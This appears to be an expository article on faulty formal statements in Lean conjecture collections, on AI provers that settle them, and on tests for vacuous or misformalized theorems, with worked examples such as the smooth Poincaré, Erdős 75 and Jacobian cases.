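An n-dimensional manifold is a space that looks like ordinary n-dimensional space near every point. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold, and the sphere S⁴ is its four-dimensional counterpart. Two spaces are homeomorphic if some one-to-one correspondence between them is continuous in both directions. Homotopy equivalence is a looser relation that also allows shrinking parts of a space, so a solid ball is homotopy equivalent to a single point.

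The generalized Poincaré conjecture states that every n-dimensional manifold homotopy equivalent to a sphere is homeomorphic to it. Mathematicians have proved this in every dimension. The smooth version requires a diffeomorphism, a correspondence that is also differentiable in both directions. Lean's *4D topological Poincaré conjecture (Freedman)*, a problem page for Michael Freedman's 1982 theorem on the four-dimensional case, notes that the smooth version in four dimensions is still open.

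Freedman's theorem on that page begins "Every Hausdorff 4-manifold". A space is Hausdorff if any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Topologists usually include this condition in the definition of a manifold without restating it, and Google DeepMind's *The Poincaré Conjecture*, the documentation page for the repository's file, describes the general conjecture as being about "any n-dimensional manifold". In Mathlib, however, a smooth manifold need not be Hausdorff, so a formalizer who wants the condition has to add the hypothesis `T2Space`. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reported that the repository's definition of the smooth conjecture lacked this hypothesis.

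The condition is easy to forget because everyday spaces satisfy it. The usual example of a space that doesn't is the line with two origins, which is made by gluing two copies of the real line together at every point except 0. Each of the two zeros has a neighbourhood that looks like an ordinary interval, but any neighbourhood of one zero overlaps any neighbourhood of the other, because they share the points just to the left and right.

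Doubling one point of S⁴ in this way would not refute the formal statement, because the result is no longer homotopy equivalent to S⁴. A slightly larger change works. Mark two balls in S⁴ with the same centre, one inside the other, both without their boundaries. Take a second copy of the larger ball and glue it to the sphere along the smaller ball only. The copy is then like a sticker that holds in the middle and is loose around the edge. This space has the properties the disproof needs:

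- It is a smooth manifold in Mathlib's sense, since every point lies either in the original sphere or in the copied ball, and the two fit together smoothly where they overlap.
- It is not Hausdorff. Every point on the boundary of the smaller ball now exists twice, once in the sphere and once in the copy, and any neighbourhoods of the two versions overlap inside the smaller ball.
- It is homotopy equivalent to S⁴. One can shrink the larger ball, in the sphere and in the copy at the same time, until it fits inside the smaller one. The whole copy then lies in the part that it shares with the sphere.

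Since S⁴ is Hausdorff, and any space homeomorphic to a Hausdorff space is also Hausdorff, the new space is not homeomorphic to S⁴, let alone diffeomorphic. The formal statement is therefore false. This disproof does not address the real problem, which is whether an ordinary Hausdorff manifold can be homeomorphic to S⁴ without being diffeomorphic to it. The same construction also works in dimension three, where the smooth conjecture is a known theorem, so checking the definition against that case could also have exposed the error.

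h1, a prover from researchers at Meta, found a short disproof. It keeps a language model working on a Lean file until a checker accepts the result or the budget runs out. The researchers were running it on a large set of the repository's open problems. Around the same time, a contributor, Deicyde, corrected the statement in the repository. According to Moalla and colleagues, the correction adds the Hausdorff hypothesis and includes a Lean counterexample to the old statement.

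### Erdős Problem 75: a faulty statement with a harder solution

An error in the source doesn't always make a problem trivial. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, on the 700 Erdős problems that the website then listed as open. Human graders judged 63 of its solutions technically correct, but 50 of these did not address the problem Erdős intended. Most often Aletheia had misread a technical term because nobody had given it the website's definitions. For Problem 75, the error was in one of Erdős's own papers.

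The website's version of the problem was whether some graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ has large independent sets (sets of vertices with no edges between them) in all its finite subgraphs. Large here means that, for every ε > 0, each subgraph on n vertices contains an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices once n is large enough.

Aletheia answered yes using a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem provides graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ whose finite subgraphs need very few colours for their size. Aletheia chose one in which every subgraph on n vertices needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours. The most common colour then appears on at least n/(log₂(log₂ n) + 3) vertices, which is more than n^(1−ε) for large n, and these vertices form an independent set.

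The website also had a stronger version, in which the independent set must contain at least a fixed fraction of the n vertices. Another internal model answered this too, but its argument had a gap that the human authors closed by assuming the continuum hypothesis. The argument used a graph whose vertices are pairs (x, y) with x < y, taken from an ordered set D, and whose edges join each (x, y) to each (y, z). To find a large independent set among n vertices, one can randomly divide the elements in those pairs into two groups and keep only the pairs with x in the first group and y in the second. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so some division keeps at least n/4 of them. If (x, y) and (y, z) were both kept, y would be in both groups, so the kept pairs are independent.

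Outside experts then pointed out that the website's problem was not the intended one. The error came from a 1995 paper by Erdős, which the website had copied accurately. He had stated the problem correctly in two other papers, one from 1982. In the stronger version, the missing condition is that the graph has only ℵ₁ vertices. That condition rules out the solution above, which needs a set D with more than ℵ₁ elements. If D has only ℵ₁ elements, a lemma from the same solution shows that ℵ₀ colours are enough for the whole graph.

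It took specialists who already knew the intended question to find the flaw in Problem 75, and no one had suspected it from the length of the solution. Feng and colleagues compare it with Problem 124, where they consider the flaw more obvious because the solution was a trivial reduction to the literature.

### Why some errors lead to a proof and others to a disproof

| Problem | How the faulty version differed | Where the error arose | What happened to the faulty version |
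|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős 728 | No upper bound on a + b, and no limit on ε | Source | Short proof |
| Erdős 918 | "Exactly ℵ₀" instead of "at most ℵ₀" | Source | Short disproof |
| Smooth Poincaré, dimension 4 | No Hausdorff condition | Translation | Short disproof |
| Erdős 75 | No limit on the number of vertices (stronger version) | Source | Substantial proof |

As with the faulty definition of odd coefficients, whether a prover finds a proof or a disproof depends on the role of the faulty condition in the statement, not on where the error came from. The formal statements of Problems 728 and 75 omitted a condition on something the solver had to find, which made the search easier. The formal statement of the Poincaré conjecture omitted a condition on the spaces the claim was about, which admitted counterexamples. The formal statement of Problem 918 was too demanding, because no graph can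 satisfy its "exactly ℵ₀" condition.

The Poincaré error is best counted as a translation error, because the usual definition of a manifold includes the Hausdorff condition and the formalizer dropped it by using Mathlib's broader definition. It could also count as an error from an implicit convention, since informal statements of the conjecture rarely mention the condition.

Three of the four errors came from the source, a much higher share than usual. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 misformalizations, and *Formal Conjectures* attributes only 15 of them to reporting errors and one, Problem 728, to a mathematical error in the source. Source errors probably attract more attention because correcting one changes the problem for everyone working on it, while adding a missing hypothesis in Lean usually changes a single file.

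## How strongly does an unexpectedly easy proof suggest a faulty statement?

Nearly all the easy proofs described so far exposed a fault in some statement, but most of them became known for that reason, so they don't show how often a faulty statement is the cause. An easy proof can have at least four other causes. Perhaps nobody had seriously tried the problem, or somebody solved it long ago in a little-read paper. The prover may have found a short argument that experts missed, or a bug may have made the checker accept a wrong proof.

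### Buzzard and Hanson on short proofs

When Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 appeared, Buzzard treated its shortness as a reason for caution. He wrote in Nguyễn's thread that most interesting problems in mathematics are unlikely to have a very short solution. In support, he cited a theorem of logic that for every number B, there is a provable statement whose shortest proof is at least B times as long as the statement.

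The theorem holds because no algorithm can decide which statements of arithmetic are provable. Suppose every provable statement had a proof at most a million times its own length. To decide whether a given statement is provable, a computer could then generate every text up to that length and check whether any of them is a proof of it. This would take extremely long, but it would always finish. Since no such algorithm exists, some provable statements need longer proofs, and the same argument works for any other multiple.

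James Hanson replied that Buzzard would normally dismiss the statements one gets this way, from Gödel's speed-up theorem, as manufactured. A typical example is "this sentence has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", written in the language of arithmetic. If such a short proof existed, a finite check would confirm it and so refute the sentence, which cannot happen in a consistent system. The sentence is therefore true. One can prove it by checking every shorter text, but any proof of it is enormous.

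Hanson pointed out that no theorem guarantees that *interesting* statements need long proofs. Nobody can rule out an elementary three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He also mentioned Go, where strong programs changed how people play the opening because humans had long overlooked better strategies. Hanson objected only to Buzzard's reasoning, and still thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written Problem 124 down wrong.

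Hanson is right that the theorem guarantees that some statements have long proofs but doesn't show how many of them are interesting problems. But Buzzard's claim can be defended without the theorem, because mathematicians have spent decades looking for short proofs of famous problems and have rarely found them. This is good evidence about problems that many people have tried, but it hardly applies to one that Bloom copied onto his website without attempting it.

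Later in the thread, Timothy Chow questioned whether length is the main thing that makes a problem hard. Mathematicians completed the very long proof of the classification of finite simple groups, while many hard conjectures presumably have much shorter proofs that nobody has found. So a short proof may still have been very hard to find.

For a famous enough problem, a proof's shortness alone is still a good reason for doubt. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. In *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, Sweeney (2025) asked the Lean community about a claimed proof without any `sorry`. Michael Rothgang answered within minutes that a proof of only 140 lines felt impossible to him. So many people have worked on this problem that a mistake was far more likely than a short proof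 they had all missed.

### A calculation with hypothetical numbers

Bayes' rule can measure how strongly a proof suggests that the statement is faulty. It requires three numbers: the share of statements that are faulty, how often the prover settles a faulty one, and how often it settles a sound one. The numbers in this calculation are hypothetical.

Suppose a list has 1,000 open statements, and 50 of them have a fault that makes them easy to settle. A prover settles 40 of those 50. It also settles 1% of the 950 sound statements, which is 9.5 on average. About 81% of the statements it settles (40 of 49.5) are therefore faulty. A statement picked at random from the list has only a 5% chance of being faulty in this way, so an easy proof is strong evidence of a fault.

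Now suppose a stronger prover settles the same 40 faulty statements along with 5% of the sound ones, which is 47.5. The faulty share of its successes falls to 40 out of 87.5, or about 46%. It exposes just as many faults, but they are harder to pick out among the larger number of real solutions.

| Share of sound statements settled | Sound statements settled | Faulty statements settled | Faulty share of successes |
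|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 40 | 98% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 40 | 81% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 40 | 46% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |

A better success rate on the faulty statements doesn't help much. If the stronger prover settled all 50, the share would only rise from 46% to 51%. Writing the rule in terms of odds makes the reason clear:

odds after the proof = odds before × (success rate on faulty statements ÷ success rate on sound ones).

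The prior odds of a fault are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. With the weaker prover, the ratio in brackets is 0.8/0.01 = 80, so the odds become 80 to 19 in favour of a fault. With the stronger prover, the ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16, so the odds become 16 to 19. As provers improve, the ratio must fall, because the success rate on faulty statements is close to its maximum of 1 while the rate on sound statements can still rise a lot. An easy proof therefore becomes weaker evidence of a fault.

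An unexpectedly easy proof is even weaker evidence of a faulty statement after earlier faults have been repaired. Suppose the maintainers correct the 40 faulty statements that the first prover settled, and then run the stronger one. It might settle 8 of the 10 remaining faulty statements, along with about 40 sound statements that were still open. Only about one in six of its new successes would be on faulty statements.

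The success rate on sound statements also varies greatly from problem to problem. Suppose a prover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling a correctly stated famous conjecture. More people will have read the formal statement of a famous problem, so suppose only 1% of such statements are faulty. After an easy proof, the odds are still about 81 to 1 in favour of a fault.

### What real runs have found

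The Aletheia run on 700 Erdős problems, described above, gives real figures to compare with these. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 of its answers as potentially correct. Feng and colleagues could give a definite verdict on 200 of them, and 137 of the 200 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct:

| What the answer did | Answers | Share of the 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the intended question | 50 | 79% |
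| Solved the intended problem, which the literature had already settled | 9 | 14% |
| Solved at least part of the intended problem, apparently for the first time | 4 | 6% |

The 79% and the 81% in the first calculation measure different things, though they are close. Most of Aletheia's misses came from misreading terms such as "convolution", which has two meanings. A Lean prover cannot make this mistake because the formal statement fixes every definition, but the formalizer has to interpret the same terms and may get them wrong. Some misses were also not easy, such as the harder solution to Problem 75.

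Another common explanation was an earlier solution in the literature. In five of the nine cases, Aletheia identified a published solution, and in the other four it found a solution itself that human auditors later traced to the literature. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as Feng and colleagues investigated further and consulted outside experts. They find it plausible that people had discovered these four too, years earlier, but had not considered them worth publishing.

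Some of the earlier solutions were obscure. A 1981 paper answers Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors apparently didn't realize that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

On the Erdős Problems website, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. That is a much weaker claim than saying experts have tried the problem and failed. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved were open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". In their experts' view, none of the four apparently new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and some are at the level of student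 exercises.

The results were very different for conjectures recorded in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models a simple set of tools and asked them to prove or disprove 492 of these conjectures in Lean, with a limit of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, settled 147 (30%) at an average cost of $10 per success. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44 of a random subset of 100 with a limit of $200.

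An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, had settled 44 of the 492 conjectures. A human reviewed all 44 and found no misformalization. If the reviewer missed nothing and the 44 are typical of what such a system settles, probably less than about 7% of the statements it settles are faulty. If the share were higher, the chance of 44 statements all being sound would be below 5%. Nobody has done such a review of the larger set of 147. Adamczewski expects that at least some of the 492 are misformalized and that these are easier to settle than the rest.

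Even so, an easy proof of an OEIS conjecture is probably weak evidence of a faulty statement. The conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so a formalizer has few definitions to get wrong. They are also easier targets than most open problems. A language model selected them partly as good candidates for automated proving and left out famous problems. For 47% of them, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references.

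Formal Conjectures covers a much wider range of mathematics, and an easy proof there has usually meant a faulty statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results of AlphaProof's regular runs "primarily reveals misformalizations". So whether an easy proof suggests a faulty statement or a correct one can depend on the collection it comes from.

Even within one collection, an average can mislead. Bloom warned in Nguyễn's thread that the Erdős problems vary widely in difficulty. Joseph Myers proposed running a prover on everything in Formal Conjectures as of a given date and reporting every success, failure and misformalized statement, though he added that nobody knows how hard the unsolved problems are. Feng and colleagues published their failures prominently on Terence Tao's advice. As Adamczewski complains, announcements of single solutions usually leave out how many problems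 the prover attempted. Without that number, one cannot estimate how often the prover settles sound statements.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Some surprising results are genuine. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and says it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. A result from two months later is a better comparison with the faulty statements above, because a reader can check most of it by hand.

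The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps with as many outputs as inputs. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is a number at each point, and if it is not zero, the map is one-to-one near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse and is therefore one-to-one everywhere.

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. Tao's blog post on it, What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), gives the map in full. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

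- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are 0, so the map sends this point to (−1/4, 0, 0) too and is not one-to-one. A longer but routine calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

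This disproof is about as short as the one for Problem 918, but it was much harder to find. Tao explains in his post that the determinant of a map of this degree could be a polynomial of degree up to 18. About 1,300 of its coefficients would have to be zero, while a general polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search looked very unlikely to succeed.

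Buzzard told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that the proof had already passed a check in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. A formal proof also showed that the counterexample refutes the statement of the Jacobian conjecture that was already in Formal Conjectures. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the counterexample in Isabelle/HOL, a separate proof assistant, so a fault in Lean is an unlikely explanation.

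The formal statement of the Jacobian conjecture predates the counterexample, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit. That helps, but it doesn't show by itself that the statement was faithful, since the faulty statements of Problem 728 and the smooth Poincaré conjecture also predate their easy proofs. The best evidence of faithfulness is that the counterexample also works outside Lean. It consists of three ordinary polynomials and a few ordinary points, and involves no division by zero, empty set or unstated convention that could conceal an error.

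Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation. Tao's post builds the map from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, so one can split it into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, which is why three points can share one image. (The third in the example above is (−1, 3/2, 13/2).) The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

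It matters which formal statement a proof uses. OpenAI later announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and its Lean version used the repository's existing statement with only technical changes. Another claimed Lean proof about the same equations, which had circulated in January 2026, used a statement from a different repository. Tomas Skrivan looked up that statement and concluded in an archived Zulip thread that it was wrong.

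### Faults in the checker

Also in July 2026, a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which remains open, was invalid because it relied on a kernel bug. On 28 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that let a maliciously written file get any theorem accepted, even if the reader also used Comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but the release note warns that one file could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in another checker, so it recommends keeping both checkers up to date.

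Such bugs are rare, and a prover that isn't trying to exploit them is unlikely to hit one. But a short disproof of the Collatz conjecture is so improbable that even a rare bug becomes a serious possible explanation, along with a faulty statement. The two are usually easy to tell apart. A bug that lets the kernel accept a contradiction can "prove" any statement, including 0 = 1, so the argument need not involve the Collatz conjecture at all. If the statement is faulty, an independent checker will still accept the proof.

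Some faults lie outside the kernel and are easier to detect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. This mismatch produced a contradiction, and from it a "proof" of Fermat's theorem. The proof relied on an extra axiom that the compiler is correct, and running `#print axioms` would reveal that axiom.

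Checkers can also disagree for more ordinary reasons. Adamczewski first used SafeVerify to check the proofs of the OEIS conjectures and later ran Comparator on Claude Opus 4.8's submissions. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that had failed the first check only because SafeVerify ran out of resources. The model's score fell from 147 to 144, too small a difference to affect any conclusion about how often provers succeed.

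### Which signs of ease keep their value

"Easy" can refer to several things, and not all of them lose their value as provers improve.

Proof length is the easiest sign to measure, but it is unreliable because a sound statement can have a short proof or disproof and a faulty one can need a long one. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits in a few lines, though the conjecture was correctly stated, while the faulty version of Problem 75 needed a substantial argument. Length also depends on what Mathlib already contains, since a proof that can cite a powerful theorem may take one line. As provers improve, they will find more of the short proofs that Chow believes people have missed, so a short proof will become less suspicious.

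The amount of computing a prover needs has a similar weakness, because it depends on the prover as well as the problem. Adamczewski found that the share of OEIS conjectures settled rises by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. A limit of $5 instead of $50 would therefore still leave a success rate of something like 20%, which is far too high for a cheap proof to suggest a fault. One way around this is to keep an old, weak prover as a fixed standard. If `omega` or another simple tactic settles a supposedly hard problem, that is just as suspicious however good the best provers have become.

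Checking which parts of the statement the proof uses is more informative. The disproof of Problem 918 did not use the chromatic number of the whole graph, and the vacuous proof about odd coefficients would not use the Mahler measure. An unused part is a warning sign however strong the prover is, but it can be a false alarm. Authors often include a hypothesis for convenience that turns out to be unnecessary, and a proof that doesn't need it establishes a more general theorem. In Problem 124, the hypothesis that Aristotle's proof did not use was itself the formalizer's mistake.

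The best of these signs is probably a degenerate witness, an example at the edge of what the statement allows, such as n = 1 in Problem 728 or x = 0 in a question about 1/x. A mathematician can usually see at once that whoever posed the problem would have excluded it. Stronger provers will not make such examples more relevant to the intended question. But some faulty statements have less obvious counterexamples, like the glued space that refutes the faulty Poincaré statement. And a small example sometimes refutes a correctly stated conjecture.

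Checking the witness can restore much of the information that a proof's ease no longer provides. In the hypothetical calculation, the stronger prover succeeds on 40 faulty statements and 47.5 sound ones. Suppose half of the faulty successes rely on a degenerate witness, but only one in 50 of the sound ones do. Then about 95% of the successes with a degenerate witness are faulty, compared with 46% of all successes. About 30% of the remaining successes are faulty, which is still too high to accept a result without reading the statement.

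## How can a prover be set to attack a statement on purpose?

When a prover is looking for solutions, it exposes a faulty statement only by luck. One can also use a prover as a tester, by giving it related statements to prove whose proofs would point to a fault in the original. Most theorems have the form "for all x, if H(x) then C(x)", where H stands for all the hypotheses together and C for the conclusion. There are five natural things to try on such a statement:

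| What the prover tries to prove | What a proof shows | Error it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| The statement itself, on a small budget | The statement is true and easy | Too weak or vacuous |
| The negation of the whole statement | The statement is false as written | Too strong |
| A contradiction from H alone | No x satisfies the hypotheses | Vacuous |
| C without a hypothesis that ought to matter | The statement does not depend on that hypothesis | Usually too weak |
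| The wrong answer to a special case or test lemma whose answer is known | A definition or a quantifier is wrong | Any of these |

In Lean, each of these is an ordinary theorem, and the kernel checks its proof as strictly as any other. A failed attempt is much less informative, because it only means that this prover found nothing within this budget, but it is still some evidence that the statement is not faulty. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, about 1% of the statements the first prover failed to settle are faulty, compared with 5% of the whole list.

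### Cheap proofs, contradictions and unused hypotheses

An easy proof is the most ambiguous result, for the reasons discussed with Problem 124 and the OEIS conjectures, so someone has to read the proof to find out why it was easy. The other tests give more specific results.

The vacuity test keeps the hypotheses and replaces the conclusion with `False`. For the version of the doubling theorem with the mistyped hypothesis `n < 0`, it looks like this:

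```
theorem lt_double_vacuous (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) :
    False := by
  omega
```

If the prover derives a contradiction from the hypotheses, the original theorem is vacuous, but this isn't always a fault. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that certain hypotheses contradict each other. Nobody knows whether any odd perfect numbers exist (odd numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), so proving that a theorem about them is vacuous would be a major discovery.

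If the vacuity test fails, a prover can try to prove the opposite, that some x satisfies H. One example is enough, such as the number 1 for the correct hypothesis `0 < n`. A typical example is a better test than the smallest one, because a faulty hypothesis may still admit a few trivial objects. The faulty definition of polynomial growth admitted all finite groups, so theorems that assumed it were not vacuous. But asking a prover to show that the integers satisfy it would have exposed the error.

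In the fourth test, the prover tries to prove the same conclusion with one hypothesis removed. For example, the harder version of Problem 124 requires that the bases have no common factor, and the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 show that it is false without this condition. If a formalizer included the condition but allowed exponent 0, a prover could prove the statement with or without the condition. A mathematician who knows the counterexample would then realize that the formal statement must differ from the intended one.

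A proof without the hypothesis can also be harmless. The hypothesis may follow from the others, or the theorem may hold more generally than its author realized. If a prover instead *disproves* the statement without the hypothesis, that is reassuring, because it shows that the hypothesis is needed. For example, the doubling theorem without `0 < n` fails at n = 0.

### Why the negation must include the hypotheses

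To refute "for all x, if H(x) then C(x)", one needs an x that satisfies H but not C. In Lean, the negation goes around the whole statement. For the doubling theorem with its hypothesis forgotten, this is a complete disproof:

```
theorem lt_double.disproof :
    ¬ (∀ n : ℕ, n < n + n) := by
  intro h
  have := h 0
  omega
```

It is tempting to leave the hypotheses in place and negate only the conclusion, which gives "for all x, if H(x) then not C(x)". This can go wrong in two ways:

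- It can "refute" a true statement. Under the hypothesis `n < 0`, a prover can prove both that n is smaller than its double and that it is not, since anything follows from a contradiction.
- It can miss a false statement. Without any hypothesis, the doubling theorem fails only at n = 0. The version with the negated conclusion would say that *no* n is smaller than its double, which is false at n = 1, so a prover could never prove it.

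In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the shortcut happened to give the right verdict. They were testing their prover, also called Ax-Prover, on competition problems, about a fifth of which had been formalized automatically. In one formal statement, four different primes below 100 must each be one of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the conclusion is that they add up to 190.

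The original was presumably a puzzle about using these eight *digits* once each to write four two-digit primes. No two-digit prime ends in 2, 4, 5 or 6, so those must be the tens digits, and the sum is 10·17 + 20 = 190. In the formal version, the only possible primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17.

Ax-Prover's proof sketch began with the claim that the theorem's premises were contradictory. This was wrong, because 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy all of them. Breen and his colleagues then kept the premises, changed the conclusion to say that the sum is not 190, and had Ax-Prover prove the altered theorem. They concluded that the original theorem was unprovable. That is correct, but only because the premises can be satisfied. If the premises had been contradictory, the original theorem would have been true, and Ax-Prover could still have proved the altered one.

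*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic formalization, avoids this problem by negating the full statement, quantifiers included. It first checks that the statement compiles with `sorry` as its proof. It then gives the statement and its negation to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a small open prover, and allows two attempts. The result is "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive". *FaithformBench* treats a refuted formalization as invalid. This is safe when the informal claim is known to be true, but a disproof of an open conjecture may be a real discovery, as with the Jacobian conjecture. "Proved" only means that the formal statement is true, so a statement that is too weak can pass.

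### Green's question about composite sums

Green's question, whether sets A and B of at least N^0.49 whole numbers up to N must have a composite sum, shows the negation test at work. *Formal Conjectures* gives the old and new opening lines, followed by the part they share:

```
∀ᵉ (N ≥ (1 : ℕ)) (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N),
∀ᶠ (N : ℕ) in Filter.atTop, ∀ᵉ (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N),

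  (N : ℝ) ^ (0.49 : ℝ) ≤ (A.card : ℝ) →
  (N : ℝ) ^ (0.49 : ℝ) ≤ (B.card : ℝ) →
  ∃ m ∈ (A + B), m.Composite
```

To refute the old version, a prover has to find N, A and B that satisfy every hypothesis and violate the conclusion. The counterexample from earlier, N = 1 with A = B = {1}, does this.

Negating only the conclusion would have missed this. The resulting statement, that A + B never contains a composite number, already fails at N = 2, where both sets must be {1, 2} and 2 + 2 = 4 is composite.

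Starting at N = 2 would not repair the statement, because N = 4 is also a counterexample. Since 4^0.49 is about 1.97, sets of two elements are large enough. With A = {1, 3} and B = {2, 4}, the sums are 3, 5, 5 and 7, all prime. Running the test again after that change would have exposed the second counterexample.

The actual repair, which covers only sufficiently large N, is much harder to refute. A disproof would have to show that two sets with no composite sum exist for infinitely many values of N. Such a disproof would answer the question Green meant to ask.

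### Special cases and test lemmas

The fifth test uses known facts. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to include small lemmas that each new definition should satisfy, much as programmers write tests for their code. The repository has 2,144 of these test statements and another 608 that develop the basic theory of a definition. Together these are 36.4% of all its statements, and about 98% of them have proofs. Lean can prove many with `decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by computing the answer.

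Good tests of a definition include both objects that should satisfy it and objects that should not. The polynomial 1 + 3x + 5x² should satisfy the definition of odd coefficients, but a prover can easily show that it does not satisfy the faulty version, so testing it would have exposed the error.

Hadamard matrices show why the second kind matters. These are square matrices with entries 1 and −1 in which any two different rows have dot product 0. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. If a formalizer mistakenly allowed 0 as an entry, the identity matrix would qualify at every size and the conjecture would be trivial. A prover could expose the mistake by refuting the lemma that no Hadamard matrix of size 3 exists, using the identity matrix as a counterexample. Under the correct definition the lemma is true, because the dot product of two rows would be a sum of three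 terms that are each 1 or −1, which is odd and cannot be 0.

Stating special cases alongside the general conjecture also helps. For the Hadamard conjecture, these include the known cases, which *Formal Conjectures* gives as sizes 4k for k up to 166, and the first open case, k = 167. A disproof of a known case would point to a faulty definition.

The first formal version of Erdős Problem 274 had an error that a special case could have exposed. The problem is whether a group can be divided into several cosets of different sizes, with each element in exactly one of them. A coset is a subgroup or a shifted copy of one. The formal version used Mathlib's `Partition` for subgroups, but its covering condition only requires the subgroups to *generate* the group, meaning that every element of the group can be obtained by combining elements of the subgroups.

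In the group of numbers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes and together generate the whole group, since 3 − 2 = 1. They therefore meet the first formal version's conditions, although they share 0 and neither contains 1 or 5.

For this group, one can work out the real answer by hand. The size of a coset must divide 6, so the only possible combination of different sizes is 1 + 2 + 3. A coset of size 3 consists of all the even numbers or all the odd ones. A coset of size 2 has the form {a, a + 3}, which contains one even and one odd number, so it overlaps any coset of size 3 and no such division exists. If a prover had proved that one does exist, it would have exposed the faulty definition without having to prove anything about groups in general.

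A failed test lemma also narrows down the error more than a disproof of the main statement does, because it concerns one definition. Even if all the lemmas pass, the statement may still combine its definitions incorrectly. The original version of Green's question used only standard definitions, so no test of them would have caught the error.

### Vacuity detection in hardware

Hardware engineers had the same problem in the 1990s. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model of a circuit can reach, to determine whether the model satisfies a specification. A typical specification is that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. If a mistake in the model prevents requests from ever occurring, the model still satisfies the specification, and the engineers may believe that the circuit works.

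Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) that, in their experience, about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its modelled environment. The figure comes from early-stage hardware projects, so it doesn't measure how common vacuous statements are in mathematics. But it shows that experienced people write vacuous specifications often enough to make a routine check worthwhile.

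They counted a pass as vacuous if some part of the specification could be replaced with anything without changing the result. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a much larger class of specifications in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999). They showed that, instead of trying every possible replacement, it is enough to replace each part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the specification harder to satisfy.

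One can test the specification "if there is a request, an acknowledgement eventually follows" by replacing one of its parts. Replacing the acknowledgement part with "false" gives the claim that no request ever occurs. Replacing the request with "true" gives the claim that acknowledgements keep coming even without requests. If the circuit satisfies either claim, the original specification passed for the wrong reason. These two checks are the same as two of the tests for theorems, deriving a contradiction from H and proving C without H.

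Beer and his colleagues also had their tool produce an example of the circuit satisfying the specification in a non-trivial way. This corresponds to finding an x that satisfies H.

A model checker works on a finite model, so with enough time and memory it always reaches an answer. If it finds no vacuity, there is none of the kind it checks for. No algorithm can decide vacuity for mathematical statements in general.

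### Quickcheck, Nitpick and Plausible

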